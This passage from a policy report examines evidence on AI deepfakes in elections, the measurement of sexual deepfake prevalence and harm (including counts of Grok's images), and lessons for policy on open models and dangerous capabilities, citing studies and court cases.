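On 24 September 2026, the FTC announced a review of whether online platforms should have to verify advertisers, screen their advertisements, and stop serving those who run confirmed scams. Mondaq cites a report, also mentioned in the FTC's notice, which found that scam advertisers had an average of 151 advertisements removed each, so deleting individual advertisements did not stop them. Rules on advertisers could reduce investment fraud, the largest category of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, but would do little to stop telephone scams that use cloned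 voices. The FTC took comments until 30 November but has not yet proposed wording for a rule, and the procedure it must follow is slower than ordinary federal rulemaking.

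## Deepfakes in elections

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's urged them not to vote. The flood of such deepfakes that many observers expected in that year's elections did not come. American campaigns began using AI-generated advertising on a large scale in 2026, and many of the candidates it supported lost.

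### The forecasts

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Brookings reported that American intelligence officials had warned that foreign influence campaigns would use AI and that wider access to AI tools would bring a flood of political deepfakes. Six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information.

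That August, Hany Farid made a vaguer forecast that almost no result could have disproved. He wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that such material would "definitely" affect the election, but that nobody knew how much.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that the fears were overblown. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University expected little change because AI makes it easier to produce false content but not to get people to see it.

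### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On the morning of Saturday 20 January, he emailed it to a New Orleans magician, who used ElevenLabs' software to make the recording and sent back two versions about 75 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The message asked people to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

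According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer disguised the source of the calls by using the phone number of a political committee's treasurer, which he found in public filings. The committee was urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot, and its treasurer's number appeared on recipients' phones. A company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening.

The treasurer complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning. Investigators followed the calls back through the companies that had carried them. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first provider. Lingo named Life Corp., and Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. Pindrop, an audio-security firm, separately concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs, but investigators could identify Kramer from telephone records and emails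 without analysing the voice.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying a misleading caller ID number with intent to defraud and cause harm. That offence does not depend on what a call says, so he could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impersonator. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reports that the FCC had also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo over its caller ID duties, and that the company agreed to pay $1 million.

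In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

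The calls could not have changed the result. Biden won on write-in votes by more than 50,000, so he would still have won if every call had kept one of his supporters at home. Nobody measured how many people they kept at home. If Kramer wanted new rules, he was more successful, since the FCC issued its ruling on cloned voices 18 days after the calls and 16 states passed laws on AI in elections that year, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024).

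### Counts from 2023 to 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan tested their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to speak to voters.

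They estimated the cost of making something similar without AI for each of the 39 deceptive cases, which included four financial scams. It never exceeded a few hundred dollars. People were already making deceptive content without AI. For example, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found that such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

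These counts miss anything that circulated only in private chats. The cost estimates compare a single fake made with AI to a single fake made without it. A campaign that wanted a hundred different recordings by the next morning would save far more by using AI than Kramer did.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached similar conclusions. The institute's researchers found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or still to come in 2024, according to King's College London (2024). Later that year, the institute confirmed 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It concluded that these did not meaningfully affect the results, according to IET (2024). Gilbert + Tobin (2024) reports that the institute found far more cases in the US campaign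 but still called the volume "relatively moderate".

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote, but she had been well ahead in the polls, so her win is weak evidence of what the same video could do in a close race.

### Slovakia in 2023

The best-known claim that a deepfake swung an election concerns a fabricated recording of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia. It spread in the last two days before the vote, when the law restricted campaigning and media coverage. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer, by 18 per cent to 23.

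Smer won by about 148,000 votes. To account for that margin, the recording would have had to move 74,000 of Progressive Slovakia's would-be voters, about one in eight, to Smer, or keep twice as many at home. Smer had also led most polls for months.

The result looked like a sudden reversal partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia first. But exit polls are taken after people vote, so they already reflected any effect of the recording. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that commentators neglected other causes, including Slovaks' low trust in institutions and politicians who spread false claims themselves. The recording may have turned some voters away from Šimečka, but there is no good evidence that he lost because of it.

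### The midterms of November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, identified only about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in 2024. The table shows how quickly that changed in 2026. Its figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, its September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026).

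| Count published or made in 2026 | AI advertisements found | Spending | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| Weekend before 3 November | close to 300 | over $187 million | – |

The totals are minimums, because an advertisement can use AI without anyone noticing. They also include advertisements that are not deepfakes. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in ancient armour inside a Trojan horse. Others were closer to deepfakes, such as a realistic video of him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

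More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). El-Sayed won anyway, and so did James Talarico in Texas, whom an advertisement had shown defacing a Bible with a crayon. But Democrats did well nationally, as many polls had predicted, so these victories don't show that the advertisements failed. The advertisements may have reduced or increased the Democrats' margins. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, had earlier won his primary after a pro-Paxton AI video showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, but that doesn't show that the video worked.

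Foreign campaigns appear to have had little reach. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Some operations may still be undiscovered.

### State laws and the First Amendment

No federal law regulates deepfakes in political advertisements. More than 30 states had some kind of law on them by June 2026, most often one requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

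The growing share of advertisements without a disclaimer suggests that these laws have had limited influence, but campaigns did not necessarily break them. Many advertisements ran where no rule applied, and it can be unclear which ones a rule covers. OPB (2026) reports that in July 2026, Oregon officials had to decide whether a candidate's AI-generated video needed a disclaimer under a law passed to deal with deceptive deepfakes. The real share of advertisements without a disclaimer is probably higher than the table shows, because researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers.

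A few states went further and banned deceptive deepfakes. Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to make and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election, with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Offenders face up to a year in jail. KEYT noted the 30-day limit when discussing an earlier deepfake of Talarico. A campaign can release a video in spring and let it circulate until November without breaking this law.

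California's ban met stronger resistance in court. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using a clone of her voice, sued to overturn it. The law also required parodies to carry a label, which Kohls said would be large enough to fill his screen. In October 2024, a federal judge suspended most of the law, reasoning that the First Amendment protects even false political speech in many cases and that critics could answer a deepfake with their own speech. He struck the law down in August 2025. The same month, he struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post.

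Kohls and a state legislator also challenged Minnesota's ban. In January 2025, a judge refused on procedural grounds to suspend it. Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law did not threaten him, and the legislator had waited too long to ask for a suspension. The judge did not decide whether such a ban is constitutional.

Disclaimer laws are easier to defend because they let people publish the deepfake. But the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* notes that most state laws protect candidates, not the voting process. These laws might not cover a fabricated announcement that polling stations had closed, although it could do more damage on election day than an invented insult.

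### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can show how a deepfake affects people who are certain to see it. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented political scandals to more than 5,700 Americans as deepfake videos, audio recordings or text. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but audio and text convinced people about as often.

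People's beliefs about what happened are also easier to change than their political opinions. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) gave 7,609 Americans persuasive messages from a set of 72 clips, either as a video or as a transcript, with a control group that saw neither. People were more likely to believe an event had occurred when they watched the video than when they read the transcript. Video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes.

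Deepfakes can still damage a politician's reputation. Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democrat seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Viewers thought less of him afterwards, though their opinion of his party hardly changed. The study had only 278 participants and did not compare the video with a written report of the joke, which might have hurt his reputation nearly as much.

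These experiments measured the immediate effect of one message, and the deepfakes they used were made several years before 2026. More realistic videos might convince more people that an event happened, but as Wittenberg and colleagues pointed out, people can believe that without changing their political views.

### The liar's dividend

In August 2024, Donald Trump dismissed a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally as AI-generated. Other footage and thousands of witnesses confirmed that the crowd was real.

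In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how well such false denials work. More than 15,000 American adults, across five survey experiments, learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or misleading, while others read an apology or got no response. The false denial won back more support than an apology or silence, and it worked on supporters of both the politician's party and the other party.

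The denials worked when participants had read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when they had watched a video of it. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. The denials also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, though repeated exposure could. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that a slow loss of trust in institutions was a bigger threat than changed votes.

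Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. Few were deceived, but between 35 and 37 per cent of those who saw a short clip were unsure whether it was real, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the full video, which revealed that it was fake. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

### Why the measured effects were small

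Companies' safeguards had some effect. OpenAI said that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. But one company's safeguards can't explain the quiet elections, since people could use less restrictive services or open models. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), by a researcher at the Brennan Center, describes significant flaws that remained in AI companies' safeguards in October 2026. OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation only after news outlets had published the operation's fabricated articles.

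Legal and reputational risks could explain why so many election deepfakes were open jokes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which drew on interviews with influencers and political consultants in India, found that they made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, to limit those risks. This explanation applies less to anonymous or foreign operators.

Another explanation is that AI added little to what people could already do. The cheap-fake counts and Barari and colleagues' results support this. Their participants saw the deepfakes without any filter or label, so better defences cannot explain why video was no more convincing than text. The Alan Turing Institute also found that people who viewed political deepfakes often already agreed with their message. Such fakes can deepen hostility between parties, but they win over few undecided voters.

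However, the cheap-fake counts date from 2024, when campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertisements, and they may no longer hold after the growth in 2026. Much of the 2026 material was too absurd to deceive anyone, so the midterms were a poor test of convincing deepfakes.

Brookings objects that there is too little data to dismiss the threat. An effect large enough to decide a close election can be too small to measure. Suppose a deepfake moves 0.5 per cent of the people who see it from one candidate to the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, researchers would need to compare about 157,000 people who had seen the deepfake with as many who had not, all chosen at random. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

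The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the forecasts that deepfakes would flood the 2024 elections, but not to rule out small effects in particular races. Campaigns could help settle the question by showing an AI-generated advertisement in some randomly chosen districts and a conventional one with the same message in others. The difference in votes between the two groups would measure the effect of using AI.

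## Measuring prevalence and harm

A defence against deepfakes works if fewer people become victims, or victims suffer less, than they would without it. Hardly any research has measured either. Most published figures count something easier to observe, such as videos on a website or reports to the police, and people often quote them as measures of the abuse itself.

### Five quantities

Suppose Ruth's former colleague makes 40 pictures of her and posts three, which get 500 views. Researchers could count this as 40 images made, three images posted, 500 views or one victim. How much she suffers has no natural unit, and five views by people at her firm may hurt her more than the other 495.

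The numbers of videos, views and victims can differ enormously. Han and colleagues counted about 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes in 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that those videos showed only 3,800 people, an average of about 11 videos and almost 400,000 views per person. A forum with a tenth as many videos could have more victims if each video showed a different private individual.

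Defences also differ in what they reduce. A filter on a closed generator should reduce the number of fakes people make, while faster removal should reduce the number of views. The person in a removed picture is still a victim, so removal would wrongly appear to have achieved nothing in a survey that recorded only whether people had been victims.

### Web scans and the 96 per cent figure

The claim that more than 90 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic goes back to Deeptrace, a detection company later renamed Sensity. Its 2019 report, *The State of Deepfakes*, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. All the report's sources came from the English-speaking internet.

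More than 13,000 of the deepfake videos Deeptrace found were on nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography (Tech Times, 2019). These sites supplied at least 89 per cent of the sample, which largely determined the share of videos that were pornographic. Deeptrace had good reason to look there, since those sites held most of the deepfake videos anyone could find. But its scan covered only videos and missed anything people sent one another privately.

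In 2023 Home Security Heroes, a consumer website, counted 95,820 deepfake videos and put the pornographic share at 98 per cent. Its count relied heavily on dedicated sites and channels. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still cited Deeptrace's figure of 96 per cent, which was more than five years old by then. People have since posted huge numbers of joke videos made with AI, so the pornographic share may well have fallen even if the number of sexual deepfakes has not.

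Deeptrace also found that every pornographic deepfake in its sample showed a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Later studies of public collections found that nearly all the victims were women. But such collections are a poor guide to private victims. Cui and colleagues say earlier research overlooked these victims because their pictures are scattered, few people share the pictures, and the press ignores the victims.

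### Surveys

Surveys can reach victims whose pictures never appeared on a public site. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports on a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, South Korea and Poland. Of those surveyed, 8.0 per cent said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered an image of them without permission to show them in a nude or sexual way.

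*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) also reports that only 2.2 per cent of the same respondents said they had been victims of "deepfake pornography" made with AI, after reading a short description of it. For the creation of such images alone, the figure was 1.2 per cent. The survey therefore supports a figure of either 8 per cent or 1.2 per cent, depending on the question. The first question also covered ordinary photo editing, which probably explains much of the gap.

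In 2019 Asher Flynn and colleagues surveyed 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand about deepfake and digitally altered images. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports that 11.3 per cent said someone had created such an image of them. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 8.0 per cent from 2023 to show that the abuse declined after Stable Diffusion came out, because the two surveys covered different countries and age groups and used different wording. Both also measured abuse over long periods of people's lives, so neither could isolate what had happened in the past year.

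A few mistaken answers can badly distort a survey's estimate of a rare experience. If 1 per cent of people who had never been victims ticked the wrong box, a true rate of 1 per cent would appear as about 2 per cent. Surveys also miss victims who never learn that a picture exists. This may partly explain why more men (9.4 per cent) than women (6.6 per cent) reported an altered image in the 2023 survey, although public collections show almost only women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to find out when men share pictures among themselves.

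Young people seem to be at higher risk. Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. One in eight knew a victim, but that figure can't be used to count victims, because a whole class may know the same girl. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in the past year. Because the surveys asked about a single year, repeating them could show whether the number is changing.

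### Reports and incident databases

Hotlines and police forces count only the cases that reach them. In the ten-country survey, 38.8 per cent of victims of any kind of intimate image abuse had reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. Another 30.9 per cent had told nobody.

Reports can therefore rise while abuse falls. Suppose 1,000 people in a city become victims in one year and 10 per cent of them go to the police, who record 100 cases. A new law then deters some offenders, so the next year there are 800 victims. But publicity about the law leads 25 per cent of them to go to the police, who record 200 cases, twice as many as the year before.

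Better detection can also raise the number of reports, because a company that installs a new classifier will find material that was there all along. A new legal duty can have the same effect. In 2024 Congress required companies to report online enticement of children, and NCMEC's enticement reports nearly tripled that year. Some of that increase may reflect a real rise in enticement, but the total can't show how much. A single company can also cause a surge, as Amazon did when its scans of training data produced most of NCMEC's AI-linked reports.

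Incident databases depend on journalists. The AI Incident Database collects news reports and groups those about the same event into one incident, so an event with thousands of victims can count the same as an event with one. Deepfakes of Taylor Swift were certain to be included, but those of Ruth would be missing unless a newspaper wrote about them. Such databases are useful for finding new kinds of misuse, but an increase in entries may only reflect greater interest from editors.

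### Sampling Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a random sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. The Grok account posted about 4.6 million images on X in that period. Researchers sampled 20,000 of them, so each sampled image represented about 231 posted images. Software classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to roughly 3 million. The researchers found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

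Chance affects the second estimate proportionally more than the first. If the researchers had drawn another 20,000 images, the first estimate would probably have changed by about 30,000 either way, or 1 per cent. The second depends on 101 images, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors affect the larger estimate more than chance does. The software had an F1 score of 95 per cent, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of sexualised images it detected. If it wrongly flagged as many images as it missed, the errors would cancel out. The true total could be as low as 2.7 million if all the errors were wrong flags, or as high as 3.3 million if they were all missed images.

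The study counted photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as those in sexual poses. It did not examine users' requests or the original photographs, so its total may include pictures of people who had consented, pictures whose originals were already sexualised, and pictures of people Grok had invented. It is therefore wrong to call the total 3 million sexual deepfakes, and even more wrong to call it 3 million victims. Vergnolle also misstates the smaller estimate, writing that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The study did not assess whether the pictures met that legal standard, and 23,000 was its central estimate rather than a minimum.

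Three other counts provide a rough check. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of Grok's images and counted only those of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) uses 20,000 images, mostly from before the peak, collected for the research group AI Forensics. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

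| Count | Period | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% of the images collected |
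| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The four results are broadly consistent, so Grok almost certainly posted millions of sexualised images. The number showing children is less certain. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, less than a third as many as the other study found in a sample of the same size. The two studies covered different dates and judged age differently.

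All four counts covered images posted publicly on X, so they could not include images made privately in the Grok app. None measured views. Such research also depends on access that a platform can obstruct. AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research on sexual images, and Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

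### Harm to victims

The best large survey of harm, conducted in ten countries, covers all intimate image abuse, so it can't show whether deepfakes hurt people more or less than real photographs. Of the victims surveyed, 61.4 per cent said their most significant experience had harmed them in at least one way, and a third reported damage to their mental health. Women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to report such damage, and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Some victims described lasting mistrust or a fear that other people would see the pictures.

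Other victims said the abuse had not affected them, often because nobody had shared the picture. The survey did not offer "no impact" as an answer, so it may have missed some of them. It also relied on victims' own judgements of what had caused their distress. Researchers could check these judgements by comparing people's mental health before and after the abuse, but they would have to survey a very large group in advance, because few people become victims in any year.

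Evidence that deepfakes drive women out of public life comes mainly from individual cases. After a sexual deepfake of her spread in 2018, the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted online. In a UNESCO survey published in 2021, 30 per cent of women journalists who had experienced online violence said they censored themselves on social media, and 20 per cent withdrew from all online interaction. But the survey combined threats, insults and other attacks, so it does not show how much deepfakes contributed. Researchers also cannot easily count the women who decided not to stand for office because they feared becoming a target.

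The *International AI Safety Report* cites a British survey in which women were more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. It also says researchers need to learn more about how deepfakes affect women psychologically. The harm to individual victims can be severe, as many have described. There is no reliable estimate of the average harm, or any measurement of whether quick removal or good support reduces it.

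### What would have happened otherwise

A defence's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers can observe only the first, so they have to estimate the second, the counterfactual. Claims of success often leave out this estimate. StopNCII's submission figures, for example, measure only demand for the service.

Claims of failure have the same weakness. Umbach and colleagues (2024) note that people in countries with specific laws against sexual deepfakes still reported making them and being victims of them, and take this to suggest that the laws do not deter enough. But the result shows at most that the laws did not eliminate the abuse. The abuse might have been much more common without them, just as burglary might be if it were legal, and some of the incidents may have happened before the laws existed.

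Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. No gradual trend could explain such a sudden fourteenfold increase. The number fell sharply once X limited the feature to paying users, which is good evidence that the restriction reduced what the account posted. It is weaker evidence that fewer people became victims, since users could still make pictures privately.

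Most laws and services take effect slowly, and the tools improve in the meantime. The synthetic control study of the TAKE IT DOWN Act carefully estimated what would have happened without the law, but it counted posts, not victims. Experiments have shown that platforms remove pictures faster under a legal duty and that some labels inform viewers. These results are useful, but each covers a single step in the process, and there is still no good estimate of how many people any law, label or removal service has saved from becoming victims.

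### A survey that could measure a law's effect

Researchers could use repeated surveys to estimate a criminal law's effect if different places adopted it at different times. They would ask a new random sample in each place the same question every year, starting at least two or three years before the first place adopted the law. They would then compare how the answers changed in places that had adopted the law with how they changed in places that had not yet adopted it.

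Suppose that 1.2 per cent of people in each of two regions become victims each year. The first region passes a law, and its rate falls to 1.1 per cent. In the second, which has no such law, the rate rises to 1.5 per cent as the tools improve. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the law would appear to have reduced the rate by 0.1 percentage points. But if the first region's rate would have risen as much as the second's without the law, the law reduced it by 0.4 points. Researchers can check that assumption by using the earlier surveys to see whether the two rates moved together before the law.

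The question should describe what happened instead of using the word "deepfake", which people may come to understand differently. It could ask, "In the past 12 months, have you learned that someone used software to make a nude or sexual picture or video of you without your permission?" Follow-up questions could ask who made it, whether they shared it, and how the victim found out. The answers might help show whether publicity about the law only led more people to discover old pictures.

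Researchers would need to survey about 39,000 people in each of two groups of regions, both before and after the law, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent in one group while the rate in the other stayed the same. That is 156,000 interviews, and differences between regions would increase the number. The ten-country survey had fewer than 17,000 respondents, but the US National Crime Victimization Survey includes interviews with about 240,000 people a year. Umbach and colleagues recommend adding questions about intimate image abuse to that survey and its Australian equivalent, which would cost much less than starting a new one.

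Researchers could do such a study in the European Union. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires most member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, and they will probably do so at different times. Because the EU's ban on nudification tools began everywhere on the same day, it would not distort the comparison much, but this method could not measure the ban's effect. Some spillover is likely, since a law in one country may deter people in another or lead a website to move across the border. Spillover may matter less for people like Ruth than for celebrities, because private victims often know the perpetrator and live under the same law. Researchers cannot go back and survey people before a law changed, so countries that have not yet changed their laws would need to start surveying now.

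## What the case predicts for weapons-related AI capabilities

Since 2022, people have applied lessons from the deepfake case to AI that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a power grid. The companies with the best language models refuse many requests for such help, much as OpenAI refused to let DALL-E 2 draw nudes, but other companies publish the weights of models that are nearly as good. The comparison holds only to the extent that the two kinds of misuse are similar.

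### Adapting to capabilities that spread

By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required, and Bernardi and colleagues doubted that restrictions alone could cope with a growing number of developers. They want societies to prepare for misuse as well. For example, international agreements to track and prosecute terrorists could discourage them from using AI to attack a power grid, better-patched software could make an attack fail, and backup generators could keep hospitals running if one succeeded.

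Preparation also leaves the technology available for good uses. A model without knowledge of virology would be less useful to terrorists, but also to students and to scientists who study diseases. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that preparation may come too late when a danger can quickly do permanent damage.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why the time available is limited. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few companies able to afford them. Keeping a particular ability away from terrorists is harder, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling after the first model achieves it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year,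 until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She supports briefly delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer. She opposes trying to block access indefinitely, which she thinks would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

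Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the 78 election deepfakes, made a stronger case against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society brittle, because one leak can undo the whole defence and many products come to share the flaws of the same few models. They would rather strengthen the defences that any attack has to get past. Email filters can catch phishing messages, and companies can check orders for dangerous biological materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

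The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, was less confident. He pointed to dangerous abilities that AI developers had not foreseen, and thought these could justify government limits on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that such limits would gain a few months at most, because open models are no further behind than that. Enforcing them for longer would mean licensing models and restricting what researchers can publish. They accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and describe the American government's record on building resilience as "underwhelming".

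The image case supports the prediction that AI capabilities spread, but gives less support to the hope that societies will prepare in time. The US legal requirement to remove intimate images took effect almost 45 months after Stable Diffusion's open release. Governments might act faster against a possible pandemic than they did to protect women depicted in sexual deepfakes, but they would also have to do much more than pass a removal law.

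### Withholding dangerous models

By contrast, Casper and colleagues thought in 2022 that generators capable of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, but that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers a better chance of keeping up. They wanted governments to focus on the companies that develop a capability first, because there are few of them, they are rich, and they decide how much to publish.

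*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts that publishing software has usually done more good than harm, since outsiders can find flaws and help correct them, but argues that this may not hold for very capable AI models. Flaws in a model are slow to find and hard to fix, people who want to exploit them will not install the corrected version, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model to make it more dangerous.

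Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of posing the most extreme risks, and they proposed keeping some later models closed "at least initially", until safeguards improve and society is better prepared. Toner would also delay some releases and use the time. But Seger and colleagues want governments to be ready to enforce a delay through licensing or liability, whereas Toner fears what long-term enforcement would lead to.

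Stable Diffusion is good evidence that nobody can undo an open release. It is weaker evidence that withholding a model works, because OpenAI withheld DALL-E 2 and gained only a few months. A longer delay would have required every group able to build a comparable generator to withhold it too.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of an open model as the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older software or a web search. To estimate it, an analyst specifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst also considers how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states any remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against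 these steps and found six incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators added considerably to the risk of sexual deepfakes, because someone could fine-tune a model on a particular woman and share it with people who had no technical skill. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They found the existing research insufficient to settle whether open models add to the risk of biological weapons. Their judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker, so it is a poor guide to the risk from today's models.

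Comparing each new open model only with the one before can mislead when releases follow one another quickly. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent over the previous one, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the chance is about six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Comparing each model with what people could do in a fixed year, such as 2022, would reveal the increase.

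A comparison on the day of release also can't settle how much harm a model will do later, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), partly because other people may fine-tune away its protections. The decision to publish a model depends on its benefits as well as its marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the two against each other.

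### Two invented cases

A simple model shows why a policy that suits one kind of misuse can fail against another:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success × (1 − share mitigated)

Withholding a model can reduce the number of attempts and their chance of success. So can some measures that still work after the model has spread, such as criminal penalties and checks on materials. Other measures, such as removing a picture or treating patients, limit the harm after an attempt succeeds.

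In one invented case, people try to make sexual deepfakes of 100,000 different women a year, and half the attempts succeed. In the other, ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding and killing five million people. The table counts every victim equally, although death is worse.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100,000 | 10 |
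| Chance that each succeeds | 50% | 0.1% |
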